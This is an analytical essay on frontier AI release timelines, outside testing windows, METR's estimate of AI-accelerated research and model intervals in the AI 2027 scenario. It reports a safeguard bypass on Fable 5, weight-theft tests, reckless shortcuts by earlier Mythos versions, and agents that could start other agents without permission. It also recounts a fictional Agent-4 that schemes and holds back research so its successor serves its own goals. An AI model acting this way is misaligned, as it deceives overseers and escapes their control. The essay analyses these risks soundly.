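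Internal use begins partway through this process. Anthropic used to let staff work with a snapshot as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. For Mythos Preview, it added a 24-hour review before the model could act as an agent on the company's systems. A team ran about a dozen assessments in parallel. In one, they replayed a week of real coding requests from staff, and in another, security specialists checked whether the model would try to steal its own weights.

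Internal use revealed more than the formal review, which found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals but missed the most worrying behavior. Anthropic later saw a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, mostly involving earlier versions that took reckless shortcuts to finish a task. Such behavior is rare and tends to appear in long working sessions, which are hard to simulate. The review also had a 24-hour deadline, which encouraged testers to look for the most blatant failures.

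Before a public release, the developer also has to build and test safeguards against misuse. OpenAI spent "multiple weeks" attacking and strengthening those of GPT‑5.6, according to its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). It used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours of computing on one A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which get around the safeguards for many kinds of requests. That is a small amount for a frontier developer. The 35,000-chip cluster in the earlier training example, with chips about three times as fast as an A100, could do it in about seven hours. Human testers can't speed up in the same way, and someone still has to fix each weakness and check the fix.

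Other tests automate well too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes how the company took past conversations with GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the last reply in each, and graded the results automatically. This let OpenAI estimate, before any customer had tried the new model, how often it would break the company's rules in ordinary use.

Product work continues during the tests because the company has to set prices, reserve chips to serve customers and prepare versions for different uses. Safeguards can take up much of this work. In the month before Fable 5 came out, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on its cybersecurity safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It also chose to launch sooner with filters that caught more dangerous requests but blocked many harmless ones, and planned to make them more precise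 later.

The developer may then give the model to a few trusted customers before everyone else. Testing continues after release. OpenAI planned to keep running automated attacks on GPT-5.6 for as long as the model was in use.

### How long outside testers have had

Most of the testing dates below come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, who collected public information on outside testers' access from system cards and METR's reports, with AI help and some manual checks. UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute, and Apollo Research and SecureBio are independent testers.

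| Model | Release | Earliest dated step | Time before release | Testing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 14, 2023 | End of pre-training, August 2022 | About 7 months | Unknown |
| GPT-4o | May 13, 2024 | Start of outside testing, early March | About 10 weeks | Continued until late June |
| o1-preview | September 12, 2024 | METR's access, September 3 | 9 days | 6 days |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | METR's access, July 10 | 28 days | 3 weeks |
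| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | UK AISI's access, September 22 | 7 days | Less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 24, 2025 | Start of UK AISI's tests, November 13 | 11 days | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | Apollo's access, January 24 | 12 days | Unknown for Apollo, 3 working days for UK AISI |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 7, 2026, partners only | First internal use, February 24 | 42 days | 24 hours before wide internal use, later tests undated |
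| GPT-5.5 | April 23, 2026 | Start of SecureBio's tests, April 2 | 21 days | 8 days |
| GPT-5.6 | July 9, 2026 | Limited preview, June 26 | 13 days | "Multiple weeks" on safeguards before the preview |

The rows measure release lag from different starting points, so they don't show that it has fallen from seven months to a few weeks. Only the GPT-4 row starts at the end of pre-training. Most of the others start when an outside tester got access, which may have been long after the company had a usable model. The little other evidence available suggests that lags of several months continued after GPT-4. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier. That implies a lag of about 2 to 5 months if he meant the version released in June 2024, or 6 to 9 months if he meant the October update.

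The date an evaluator gets a model doesn't show how long the evaluator spent testing it. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before release, but its evaluation took three weeks. Apollo received its first snapshot of Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch, had less time than that for testing, and declined to give a formal assessment because the necessary experiments would have taken too long. Accounts of the same evaluation can also differ, as when OpenAI put METR's work on o3 and o4-mini at 15 days and METR described it as three weeks.

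The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations of serious risks. METR had access to GPT-5 for about that long, but UK AISI had only three working days with Opus 4.6. A short period limits how much outsiders can check, though the whole evaluation may have been longer, because developers run most of their tests themselves.

Better models may also need longer tests. METR tested a pre-release snapshot of Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities because the tasks weren't hard enough. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but wanted more time and information to be confident. Automated research could therefore shorten most of the generation interval while the time needed for a convincing evaluation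 grows.

### Limited and interrupted releases in 2026

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public mainly because of its hacking ability. In tests, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to organizations that maintain important software so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers could exploit them.

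Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) presents Fable 5, released on June 9, as a public version of the withheld Mythos Preview, but Anthropic describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of a new model. On Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, Mythos 5 scored 161.3 and the best snapshot of Mythos Preview scored 158.9, with overlapping error ranges. The capability gain was therefore small, and the public got a model of this class 105 days after Anthropic's staff did.

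Fable 5 was delayed after its release. On June 12 the US government banned all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 19 days. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic says that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that a new filter blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time.

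This case could have affected research as well as customers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that the ban covered the company's own foreign employees. Unlike a restriction on customers alone, such a ban can prevent some of the people building the next model from using the newest one.

Before GPT-5.6 launched, the US government asked OpenAI to limit its release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first such advance request to an American AI company. On June 26, OpenAI started a preview for around 20 companies, whose participation the government had approved according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). General release followed on July 9. The staggered launch therefore delayed public access by up to 13 days, or less if OpenAI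 would have needed part of that time anyway.

Accounts differ on whether OpenAI needed permission for the wider release. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a source familiar with the matter says that the administration approved the release after additional testing, while a White House official says that companies alone decide when to release their models. A June 2 executive order rules out mandatory licensing. It also calls for a voluntary framework under which companies could give the government access for up to 30 days before a broader release (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI agreed to the limited preview but opposed making such a process the long-term default.

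### Why a later release need not delay the next generation

If every model has the same release lag, the lag has no effect on the interval between releases. A company that finishes a model every four months and always waits three months to release it still releases one every four months. The interval between releases changes only when the lag changes:

interval between releases = interval between ends of training + change in release lag

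The next table shows an invented company that finishes training a model every four months but holds the second one back for longer.

| Model | Training ends | Release lag | Release | Time since previous release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Month 0 | 2 months | Month 2 | |
| B | Month 4 | 5 months | Month 9 | 7 months |
| C | Month 8 | 2 months | Month 10 | 1 month |
| D | Month 12 | 2 months | Month 14 | 4 months |

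To the public, progress would seem to stall before model B and then speed up sharply. Inside the company, nothing changed.

GPT-5.6 is a mild example of how the choice of release date can change the apparent trend. Its general release on July 9 came 77 days after GPT-5.5 and 56 days before GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI's releases seem to have sped up. Using its June 26 preview instead gives intervals of 64 and 69 days, which show no speed-up.

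There is also direct evidence that models contribute to research before their public release. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 gives examples of staff using a near-final version of the model for ordinary AI development work. In one, the model built and ran tools for an interpretability experiment. In another, it picked up an unfinished evaluation pipeline and launched the evaluation on four model snapshots.

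A long release process can slow the next generation indirectly. The staff who moved to Fable 5's safeguards couldn't spend that month on other work, and a model that isn't on sale earns little money for new chips. Feedback from users also arrives later, which matters to a company that trains on it, as Cursor does. But a company that serves fewer customers can use more of its chips for research. None of these effects lengthens the interval by the full delay.

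Delaying internal use would affect research more directly, but researchers could keep working with the previous model, so a month's delay would set research back by less than a month unless the new model was much better. The 24-hour review of Mythos Preview was too short to noticeably change an interval of several months.

If progress sped up, the same release lag would leave a larger gap between a company's internal models and its public ones. At the recent trend of 14 ECI points a year, a company that releases its models three months after training has internal models 3.5 points ahead of its public ones. If progress were ten times as fast, the gap would be 35 points, or more than four generations of 8 points each. Government testing could fall behind too. At ten times today's speed, the formula for the best length of a training run gave about 32 days. If a company started training a successor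 on the day the government received a model, 30 days of testing would end just before the successor was finished.

Outsiders have few other ways to judge how fast a company is progressing. METR had unusually good access for its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers.

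### Arguments for and against holding models back

The main argument for delaying public release is that it gives defenders time. A model that can find security flaws is also useful to attackers, so Anthropic wanted the maintainers of important software to have Mythos Preview first. OpenAI also cited the benefit to defenders, but used it to argue for broad access to GPT-5.6. It judged the model better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and thought this advantage for defenders might shrink as models improved. The right choice may therefore differ between models, and it depends on how many of the people who need to fix flaws are included in a limited release.

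*Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 post from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, argues that companies shouldn't delay public release unless they also slow down development and internal use. A company might use one model to automate the research that produces a far more capable successor. If the first model has goals that its developers didn't intend, or serves only a few people, it can pass this on to the successor. Testing the successor just before public release may be too late, because by then it could pretend to be safe, influence the decision about its own release or escape.

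The post also describes what the public loses if the best models stay inside a few companies. Governments and voters are slower to notice what AI can do, power is more concentrated, and outside researchers can't study the models or use them to work on safety. The group thinks access for selected partners would miss most of the benefits of a public release. Long delays can also make the eventual release a bigger jump, which gives society less chance to adapt gradually.

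The case for delaying release depends largely on how dangerous misuse is now. The post rates the risk of catastrophe from Mythos-level models as quite low. It accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, but finds the effect over one to five years unclear. The case for delay seems stronger for biology than for hacking because, as the post acknowledges, biological attacks are probably harder to defend against. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for help with new biological weapons, but found this much less clear than for earlier models. It responded by adding filters to Fable 5 and reserving the relevant abilities for vetted users, so a company can sometimes restrict a dangerous ability without withholding the whole model.

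According to the post, the biggest drawback of early release is plausibly that it helps rivals, who can use a public model for their own AI research or train on its outputs. A long release lag might therefore lengthen competitors' generation intervals without changing the company's own. Fable 5 also includes filters to limit this help, which block narrow kinds of work on frontier models, such as building pre-training systems or designing AI chips. If the filters work, they slow rivals without delaying the release, but they also preserve some of the gap between insiders and outsiders that the AI Futures Project wants to close.

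For models that can almost or fully automate AI research, the post goes further and suggests public release before any internal use for such research. Release lag would then become part of the generation interval, since a model couldn't work on its successor until the public had it. Mythos Preview is an argument against this order, because Anthropic discovered the model's worst behavior through monitored use by its own staff, and customers might otherwise have been the first to encounter it. The post acknowledges that internal use helps companies assess their models, but suggests that they start in settings with lower stakes than AI research.

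The argument that tests before public release can come too late is convincing, but earlier release may not be the best remedy, because outsiders could also test models that are still internal. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models on a schedule that didn't depend on releases. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small groups of agents running without permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down. The exercise was voluntary, and any of the four companies could have dropped out without METR telling the public.

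## How much AI has sped up AI research so far

METR also studied whether AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, its staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and AI use. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment and did not try the unreleased models itself.

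METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the team was not unanimous and that METR would not have been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3x or 3x.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The public part of the evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR found that AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, so the last year's progress was roughly equal to two years at the old pace.

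The data include models that Anthropic never released, which METR dated by the day most employees could use them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could also fit a single jump at Mythos with no other change of pace. With the newer internal models, the estimate rose to 1.9 from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card. A single jump would have shortened one interval, while a steeper trend shortens every interval for as long as it lasts. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a combination of the two, with a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep, matched the data quite well.

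The 95 percent confidence interval around the 1.9 estimate is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other analysis choices, such as a different assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would favor the lower estimate, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

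If a generation is a fixed gain in capability, these ratios can be converted directly into intervals between generations. According to dprkay, the recent trend is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier pace of about 15. Epoch AI found a similar pace of 14 points a year for the best reasoning models on its own index. The next table starts from 15 points a year and assumes that a point means about the same on both indexes.

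| Analysis | Pace relative to before | Months per 8-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier pace | 1 | 6.4 |
| Lowest alternative estimate | 1.1 | 5.8 |
| All developers' models included | 1.4 | 4.6 |
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| Highest alternative estimate | 2.9 | 2.2 |

So an 8-point generation at Anthropic now takes somewhere between two and six months, and the main estimate is a little over three.

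### How much of it is due to AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it by a factor of about 1.8. METR called this judgment substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as a cause, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025.

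AI still mostly assists human researchers. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although staff described early signs that it soon might.

Outsiders can't check the 80 percent figure, because Anthropic redacted evidence that included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR also published no separate figures for the stages of model training. This is a serious gap for projecting the intervals between models, since faster research and faster training would affect them differently.

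Anthropic's own estimates have also risen. In April 2026 it estimated that AI was speeding up research by well under a factor of 2. In August it said publicly that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of that report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought they might already have crossed its early-warning threshold.

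As Cotra describes it, the threshold in Anthropic's current safety policy is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. Either observed or expected progress can count. Cotra read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, but based this on its overall rate of progress and the progress it expected from future models, not on progress observed from current models.

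### Whether capabilities across the industry have accelerated

METR's comparison covers one company. In April 2026 Epoch AI tested for acceleration across the industry, using four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on a coding test called WeirdML V2.

For each measure, Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that goes to infinity at a particular date. It fitted them to only the early data, checked how well they predicted the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the process. A curve that fits the noise in the earlier data does badly on this test.

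On three of the four measures, a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, did better than a single line. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. That may be because it gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on conditions like these. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

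More frequent releases can look like faster progress, and Epoch took care not to confuse the two. Suppose the underlying technology improves steadily by 12 points a year. If developers release a model once a year, the best available score stays flat between releases and averages 6 points behind the technology. If they switch to monthly releases, the average lag falls to half a point. The best score gains an extra 5.5 points on average during the switch, even though research is no faster.

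One of Epoch's remedies was to draw a straight line between each record-setting model and the next, and take a value from it for each day. In the example, yearly and monthly releases would then give the same line. Daily values also keep months with many releases from counting more than months with few. Epoch also prepared the data in three other ways, including one that used only the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its main conclusions held in all of them.

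Epoch's test is good evidence that capabilities accelerated, but weak evidence that automated research was the cause. The acceleration came in 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, and Epoch did not test for the effect of AI on research. If progress follows two straight lines, it sped up once and then held steady, so intervals between model generations would shrink once and then stay the same. But several accelerating curves fit individual measures nearly as well, so the data don't rule out intervals that keep shrinking.

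Epoch's result is also a reason to be cautious about METR's. METR's comparison period began in March 2024, before the change to reasoning models. If Anthropic progressed unusually slowly in the first part of that period, the later pace would look too fast by comparison. METR named a slow historical rate as one reason its estimate could be too high.

### What OpenAI's agents can do

According to OpenAI's November account, researchers gave its agents tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and in October 2026 the agents completed an estimated 46 percent of them without help. In March they completed 23 percent.

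If a successful attempt takes none of a researcher's time and a failed one saves none, people still have to do 54 percent of this work, so they would get through it 1.85 times as fast. In March the same calculation would have given 1.3. In practice, researchers have to check the successes, which lowers the figure, but they can use parts of the failures, which raises it.

AI agents' success varies a lot between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed 75 percent of the time at writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model.

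Better monitoring can shorten the training stage of the generation interval only by preventing time lost to problems during a run, since a run that goes well takes just as long as before. Inference code matters when a company prepares a model for customers and in reinforcement learning, where the model has to generate huge numbers of attempts. Most work on inference code still needs human engineers, so it could become a bottleneck as other tasks get faster.

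The research stage has probably changed the most. In its September account, OpenAI sorted the agents' work into six phases that Epoch AI had defined: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. In January, agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August they were doing more of everything, notably technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal part of their output. Attendance fell at the office hours that several teams held for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

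By mid-August, agents across OpenAI's research organization ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. Before June, they ran for less time than people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices in August and $2,400 in October. These figures show how heavily researchers rely on agents, but the agent hours include time spent on failed tasks. Over the six months to September, people also stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

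Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. At an 80 percent success rate, ECI scores predict task lengths 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Part of this gap may arise because researchers are likely to hand over harder tasks as agents improve, which would hold the success rate down. Even so, a gap this large is a good reason not to read METR's result, which is mostly about benchmarks with clear answers, as a doubling in the pace of everything that goes into a new model.

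### Why code output and staff surveys overstate the effect

Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) worked out what this could mean for research, though others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. If researchers used to spend a share β of their time on coding, code output has grown by a factor M and nothing else has become faster, then a standard economic model gives

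researcher uplift = M^β

Researcher uplift here is the factor by which one researcher's useful output has grown. With half of the time spent on coding, researcher uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

This result barely depends on how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. If extra code were useless without a matching amount of other work, Amdahl's law would apply and code output could have at most doubled. Since researchers produce eight times as much code, Kwa concludes that extra code must still be worth something without the matching work. That inference assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly. They may instead write code because it has become fun, or build things they would never have bothered with before, such as a web page for viewing their agents' progress.

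AI also tends to write longer code. In a METR experiment from early 2025, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Adjusting for this with Kwa's central figure of 1.83 would reduce the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold. AI probably also speeds up writing routine code more than writing code that an important experiment depends on.

Research also needs computing power, which AI help doesn't increase. Kwa cites a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which, if computing power stays the same, the speed of research grows as researcher uplift raised to the power of 0.55. The last column of this table shows the result for each of Kwa's estimates.

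| Assumption about the extra code | Researcher uplift | Speed of research overall |
|---|---|---|
| As useful as the old code | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| AI speeds up routine code most | 2.3 to 2.7 | 1.6 to 1.7 |
| The same, and AI code is 1.83 times as long | 1.8 to 2.1 | 1.4 to 1.5 |

Eight times as much code may therefore make research only 1.4 to 1.8 times as fast. Kwa's central estimate of researcher uplift is about 2.5. It could be higher, because the calculation leaves out any help with work other than coding. If AI also made that work 1.3 times as fast, the first figure in the table would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

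Staff surveys give much larger numbers. In a March 2026 Anthropic survey, the median answer was that AI had increased people's output fourfold. In informal Slack polls in October, where staff voted with emoji, the average answer was about twelvefold. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

People are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. In METR's early-2025 experiment, experienced developers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. Their inexperience with AI explains part of the slowdown, and today's tools are far better, but the experiment shows how wrong such impressions can be. METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey that was small, had coarse answer options and framed its questions poorly. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that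 the risk was very low, mainly because of other evidence.

Even when people accurately report how much AI speeds up their work, the speedup can differ from the gain in value. In a survey on AI use, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and about value, meaning how much the results were worth to the respondent's team. If AI cuts the time to make a chart from five hours to ten minutes, the task is 30 times as fast, but the gain in value is much smaller if the chart was never worth five hours of work. The speedup can also understate the gain in value, since AI makes some valuable tasks possible for the first time.

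Controlled experiments, by contrast, are now likely to underestimate the effect of AI. When METR (2026) tried to repeat its developer experiment, more developers refused to do half of their work without AI, even at $50 an hour. Of those surveyed, 30 to 50 percent held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The experiment therefore missed the people and tasks with the most to gain.

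### From faster researchers to faster progress

A twelvefold speed-up of individual researchers and a doubled pace of progress can both be true. Cotra reasons that because software is only one source of progress, it would have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. If experiments need computing power and labor in equal measure, labor has to speed up by the square of that, or roughly four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the required speed-up to perhaps ten times by now. Cotra calls this estimate very uncertain but notes that it is close to the staff's own figure.

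The same calculation gives a smaller number with Kwa's estimate. A researcher uplift of 2.8 would make software progress about 1.7 times as fast, and if software accounts for half of all progress, overall progress would be about 1.3 times as fast. Kwa's data are from the spring and cover only coding, so some of the difference may be real growth since then. Still, someone who trusts the code data more than the polls has reason to prefer the lower part of METR's range.

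### What a doubled pace means for intervals

If a generation is defined as a fixed gain in capability, doubling the pace of progress halves the interval by definition. With other definitions, the effect is smaller or unknown. If the hypothetical company introduced earlier did its research twice as fast and changed nothing else, its interval would fall from 12 months to 8. If its overall rate of progress also doubled, each new model would improve on the last by a third more than before.

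If software improves two to three times as fast as Epoch's 2025 estimate, the best length for a training run falls from 8.6 months to between 3.3 and 4.8 months, though developers would lose little by training for somewhat longer. METR's finding does not cover version numbers, and OpenAI's numbered releases showed no clear speed-up over the same year.

The pace of progress has doubled, but it may not double again. If it stays at twice the old rate, 8-point generations will keep arriving about every three months and the interval will stop shrinking. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. By Cotra's reasoning, however, even maintaining the present pace requires AI to become steadily more helpful. If AI's help stayed at its current level and computing power grew no faster than before, progress would gradually slow and the intervals would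 get longer again.

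## The intervals in the AI 2027 scenario

If AI's help with research keeps growing, the intervals between models could shrink much further. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how this might happen at OpenBrain, a fictional company three to nine months ahead of its rivals. Unlike most forecasts, it gives dates for named models, so the intervals can be read directly from the dates.

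| Model | Date | What is new | Progress multiplier | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Late 2025 | Especially good at helping with AI research | 1.5 in early 2026, 2 by January 2027 | Early 2026, then a cheaper Agent-1-mini in late 2026 |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | Almost continuous reinforcement learning | 3 | None |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | Codes better than the best humans, reasons without writing text | 4, then 10 in June and 25 in August | Only Agent-3-mini, in July 2027 |
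| Agent-4 | September 2027 | Better at AI research than any human | 50 | None |
| Agent-5 | November 2027 | Partly rewritten as readable code | About 250, going by the authors' separate forecast | Mid-2028 |

Agent-5 appears only in the "race" ending. It exists because a committee of OpenBrain and government representatives votes 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4, despite signs that it is working against the company. In the other ending, OpenBrain slows down for a few months and switches to a safer kind of system.

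If Agent-1 dates from December 2025, the intervals between successive models from Agent-1 to Agent-5 are about 13, 2, 6 and 2 months. The later intervals are all much shorter than the first, but they don't shrink steadily. Agent-4 takes three times as long to arrive as Agent-3 did, even though research is several times as fast by then.

### How much progress each interval contains

The progress multiplier can be used to estimate how much software progress, measured at the pace of human researchers, fits into each interval. The next table assumes that the multiplier grows by a constant percentage each month between the dates for which the story gives a figure.

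| Interval | Months | Average multiplier | Software progress at human pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 to Agent-2 | 13 | 1.7 | 1.9 years |
| Agent-2 to Agent-3 | 2 | 3.5 | 0.6 years |
| Agent-3 to Agent-4 | 6 | 15 | 7.4 years |
| Agent-4 to Agent-5 | 2 | 50 to 124 | 8 to 21 years |

The lower figure for the last interval keeps the multiplier at 50 until Agent-5 arrives, and the higher one lets it rise to 250.

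Agent-3 and Agent-5 each arrive two months after the previous model, but Agent-3 follows about seven months' worth of human research, less than any other model in the story, and Agent-5 follows at least eight years' worth. Agent-3 comes so soon because OpenBrain makes two breakthroughs in quick succession, which is possible but can't be derived from the speed of research.

If each generation were instead defined as two years of software progress at the pace of human researchers, roughly the gap between Agent-1 and Agent-2, the intervals would shrink steadily. On the same assumptions, they would be about 13, 4, 1.7, 0.9 and 0.6 months, and by September 2027 a new generation would arrive every two weeks.

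A year of human-pace progress may yield less capability later in the scenario than it does now, because the multiplier compares AI-assisted researchers with unaided ones at the same moment, and both may be running out of good ideas. Kokotajlo and colleagues illustrate this with a multiplier of 100. If the cost of training a model of some fixed capability used to halve every year, it would now halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only 5 to 10 times before progress leveled off. The eight or more years of human-pace progress before Agent-5 could therefore add less capability than eight years of research today.

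The last interval also depends on Agent-4's goals. In the story, Agent-4 holds back some of the research that would lead to its replacement so that it can first work out how to make Agent-5 serve those goals. Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, says Agent-4 had little room to hold research back.

### What separates one Agent from the next

In the scenario, a new model name mostly marks a new way of training or reasoning and doesn't require a new pre-training run. A model can also improve a lot without getting a new name. For example, OpenBrain keeps updating Agent-1 throughout 2026, and the model's multiplier rises from 1.5 to 2.

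OpenBrain updates Agent-2 every day, using data that the previous day's version generated, so the interval between the end of one model's training and the end of the next model's is not clearly defined. AI 2027 dates Agent-2 to January 2027 because that is when OpenBrain is post-training it and discovers what it can do.

Agent-3 incorporates the two breakthroughs. One lets the model pass a list of several thousand numbers from one step of its reasoning to the next. When today's models reason in text, each token carries at most about 17 bits of information to the next step, and the list could hold over 1,000 times as much. The other is a better version of iterated distillation and amplification, in which a model repeatedly learns from copies of itself that think for longer or work together.

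The new way of reasoning would slow pre-training. An ordinary model can process all the words of a training text at once, because the whole text is already known. Agent-3 would have to finish its internal reasoning about each word before starting on the next. Kokotajlo and colleagues guess that this is part of why companies hadn't adopted the idea by 2025, and expect it to become worthwhile as post-training makes up a larger share of training.

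Agent-4 starts as a copy of Agent-3 and gets more and better post-training, so the two would be a single generation under the pre-training rule. Agent-5 is harder to classify because Agent-4 works out how its own neural network functions and rewrites much of it as code, which is neither post-training nor a normal pre-training run.

By June 2027, OpenBrain has decided not to start giant new training runs and relies on near-continuous reinforcement learning. Software progress is by then ten times as fast as it would be without AI, which leaves computing power as the bottleneck. Kokotajlo and Lifland write in a footnote to their takeoff forecast that, in the story, OpenBrain generally doesn't retrain models from scratch after the superhuman coder arrives, although it sometimes distills a model before continuing with a new method.

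By a rough calculation, OpenBrain could achieve the story's short intervals without reusing old weights, but it would be much harder. In the forecast, OpenBrain has the equivalent of about 10 million H100 chips in 2027. If a quarter of them trained a new model at 40 percent utilization, a run of 10^28 FLOP, the size OpenBrain's new data centers can handle in the story, would take about 116 days. That is almost twice as long as the interval before Agent-3 or Agent-5. A smaller run could fit. In 32 days, the best length for a run when software improves ten times as fast as Epoch AI's 2025 estimate, the same chips could perform 2.8 × 10^27 FLOP, about two thirds of what Agent-1 took.

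The public would see a different sequence: Agent-1 in early 2026, Agent-1-mini in late 2026, Agent-3-mini in July 2027 and Agent-5 in mid-2028. These releases stay roughly 8 to 11 months apart while the multiplier inside the company rises from 1.5 to at least 50. Someone who tracked only release dates would miss the acceleration, although the jump in ability between releases would be hard to overlook. Outside evaluators get Agent-3-mini a week before its release, when OpenBrain has had the full Agent-3 for about four months.

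### The milestone calculation

Kokotajlo and Lifland's takeoff forecast is separate from the story and contains no sequence of models. It starts from the superhuman coder in March 2027 and estimates the time to the superhuman AI researcher and then to two further milestones:

- A superintelligent AI researcher surpasses the company's best human researcher by twice as much as that person surpasses the median one.
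- Artificial superintelligence is far better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

For each step, AI 2027 estimates how long human researchers would need without AI help or additional computing power. It then divides this time by the progress multiplier, which rises as the AI improves.

The step from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher shows how this works. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider four possibilities for what the coder still lacks:

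| What is missing | Probability | Human-only time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or almost nothing | 15% | 0 years |
| Skills that take no more computation to train than the coder did | 25% | 2 years |
| Skills that take much more computation to train | 30% | About 5 years |
| A scientific advance, such as learning from less data | 30% | About 5 years |

The estimate for this step is a 15 percent chance of zero years of work and otherwise a median of 4 years. The multiplier is 5 at the start of the step and 25 at the end. Four years of work would take 9.6 months at a constant multiplier of 5 and just under 2 months at 25, so the projected time should fall between those two figures.

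They interpolate the multiplier exponentially. If it rises exponentially with the share of the work already done, a step with human-only time H that takes the multiplier from m₁ to m₂ lasts

calendar time = (H / m₁) × (1 − m₁ / m₂) / ln(m₂ / m₁)

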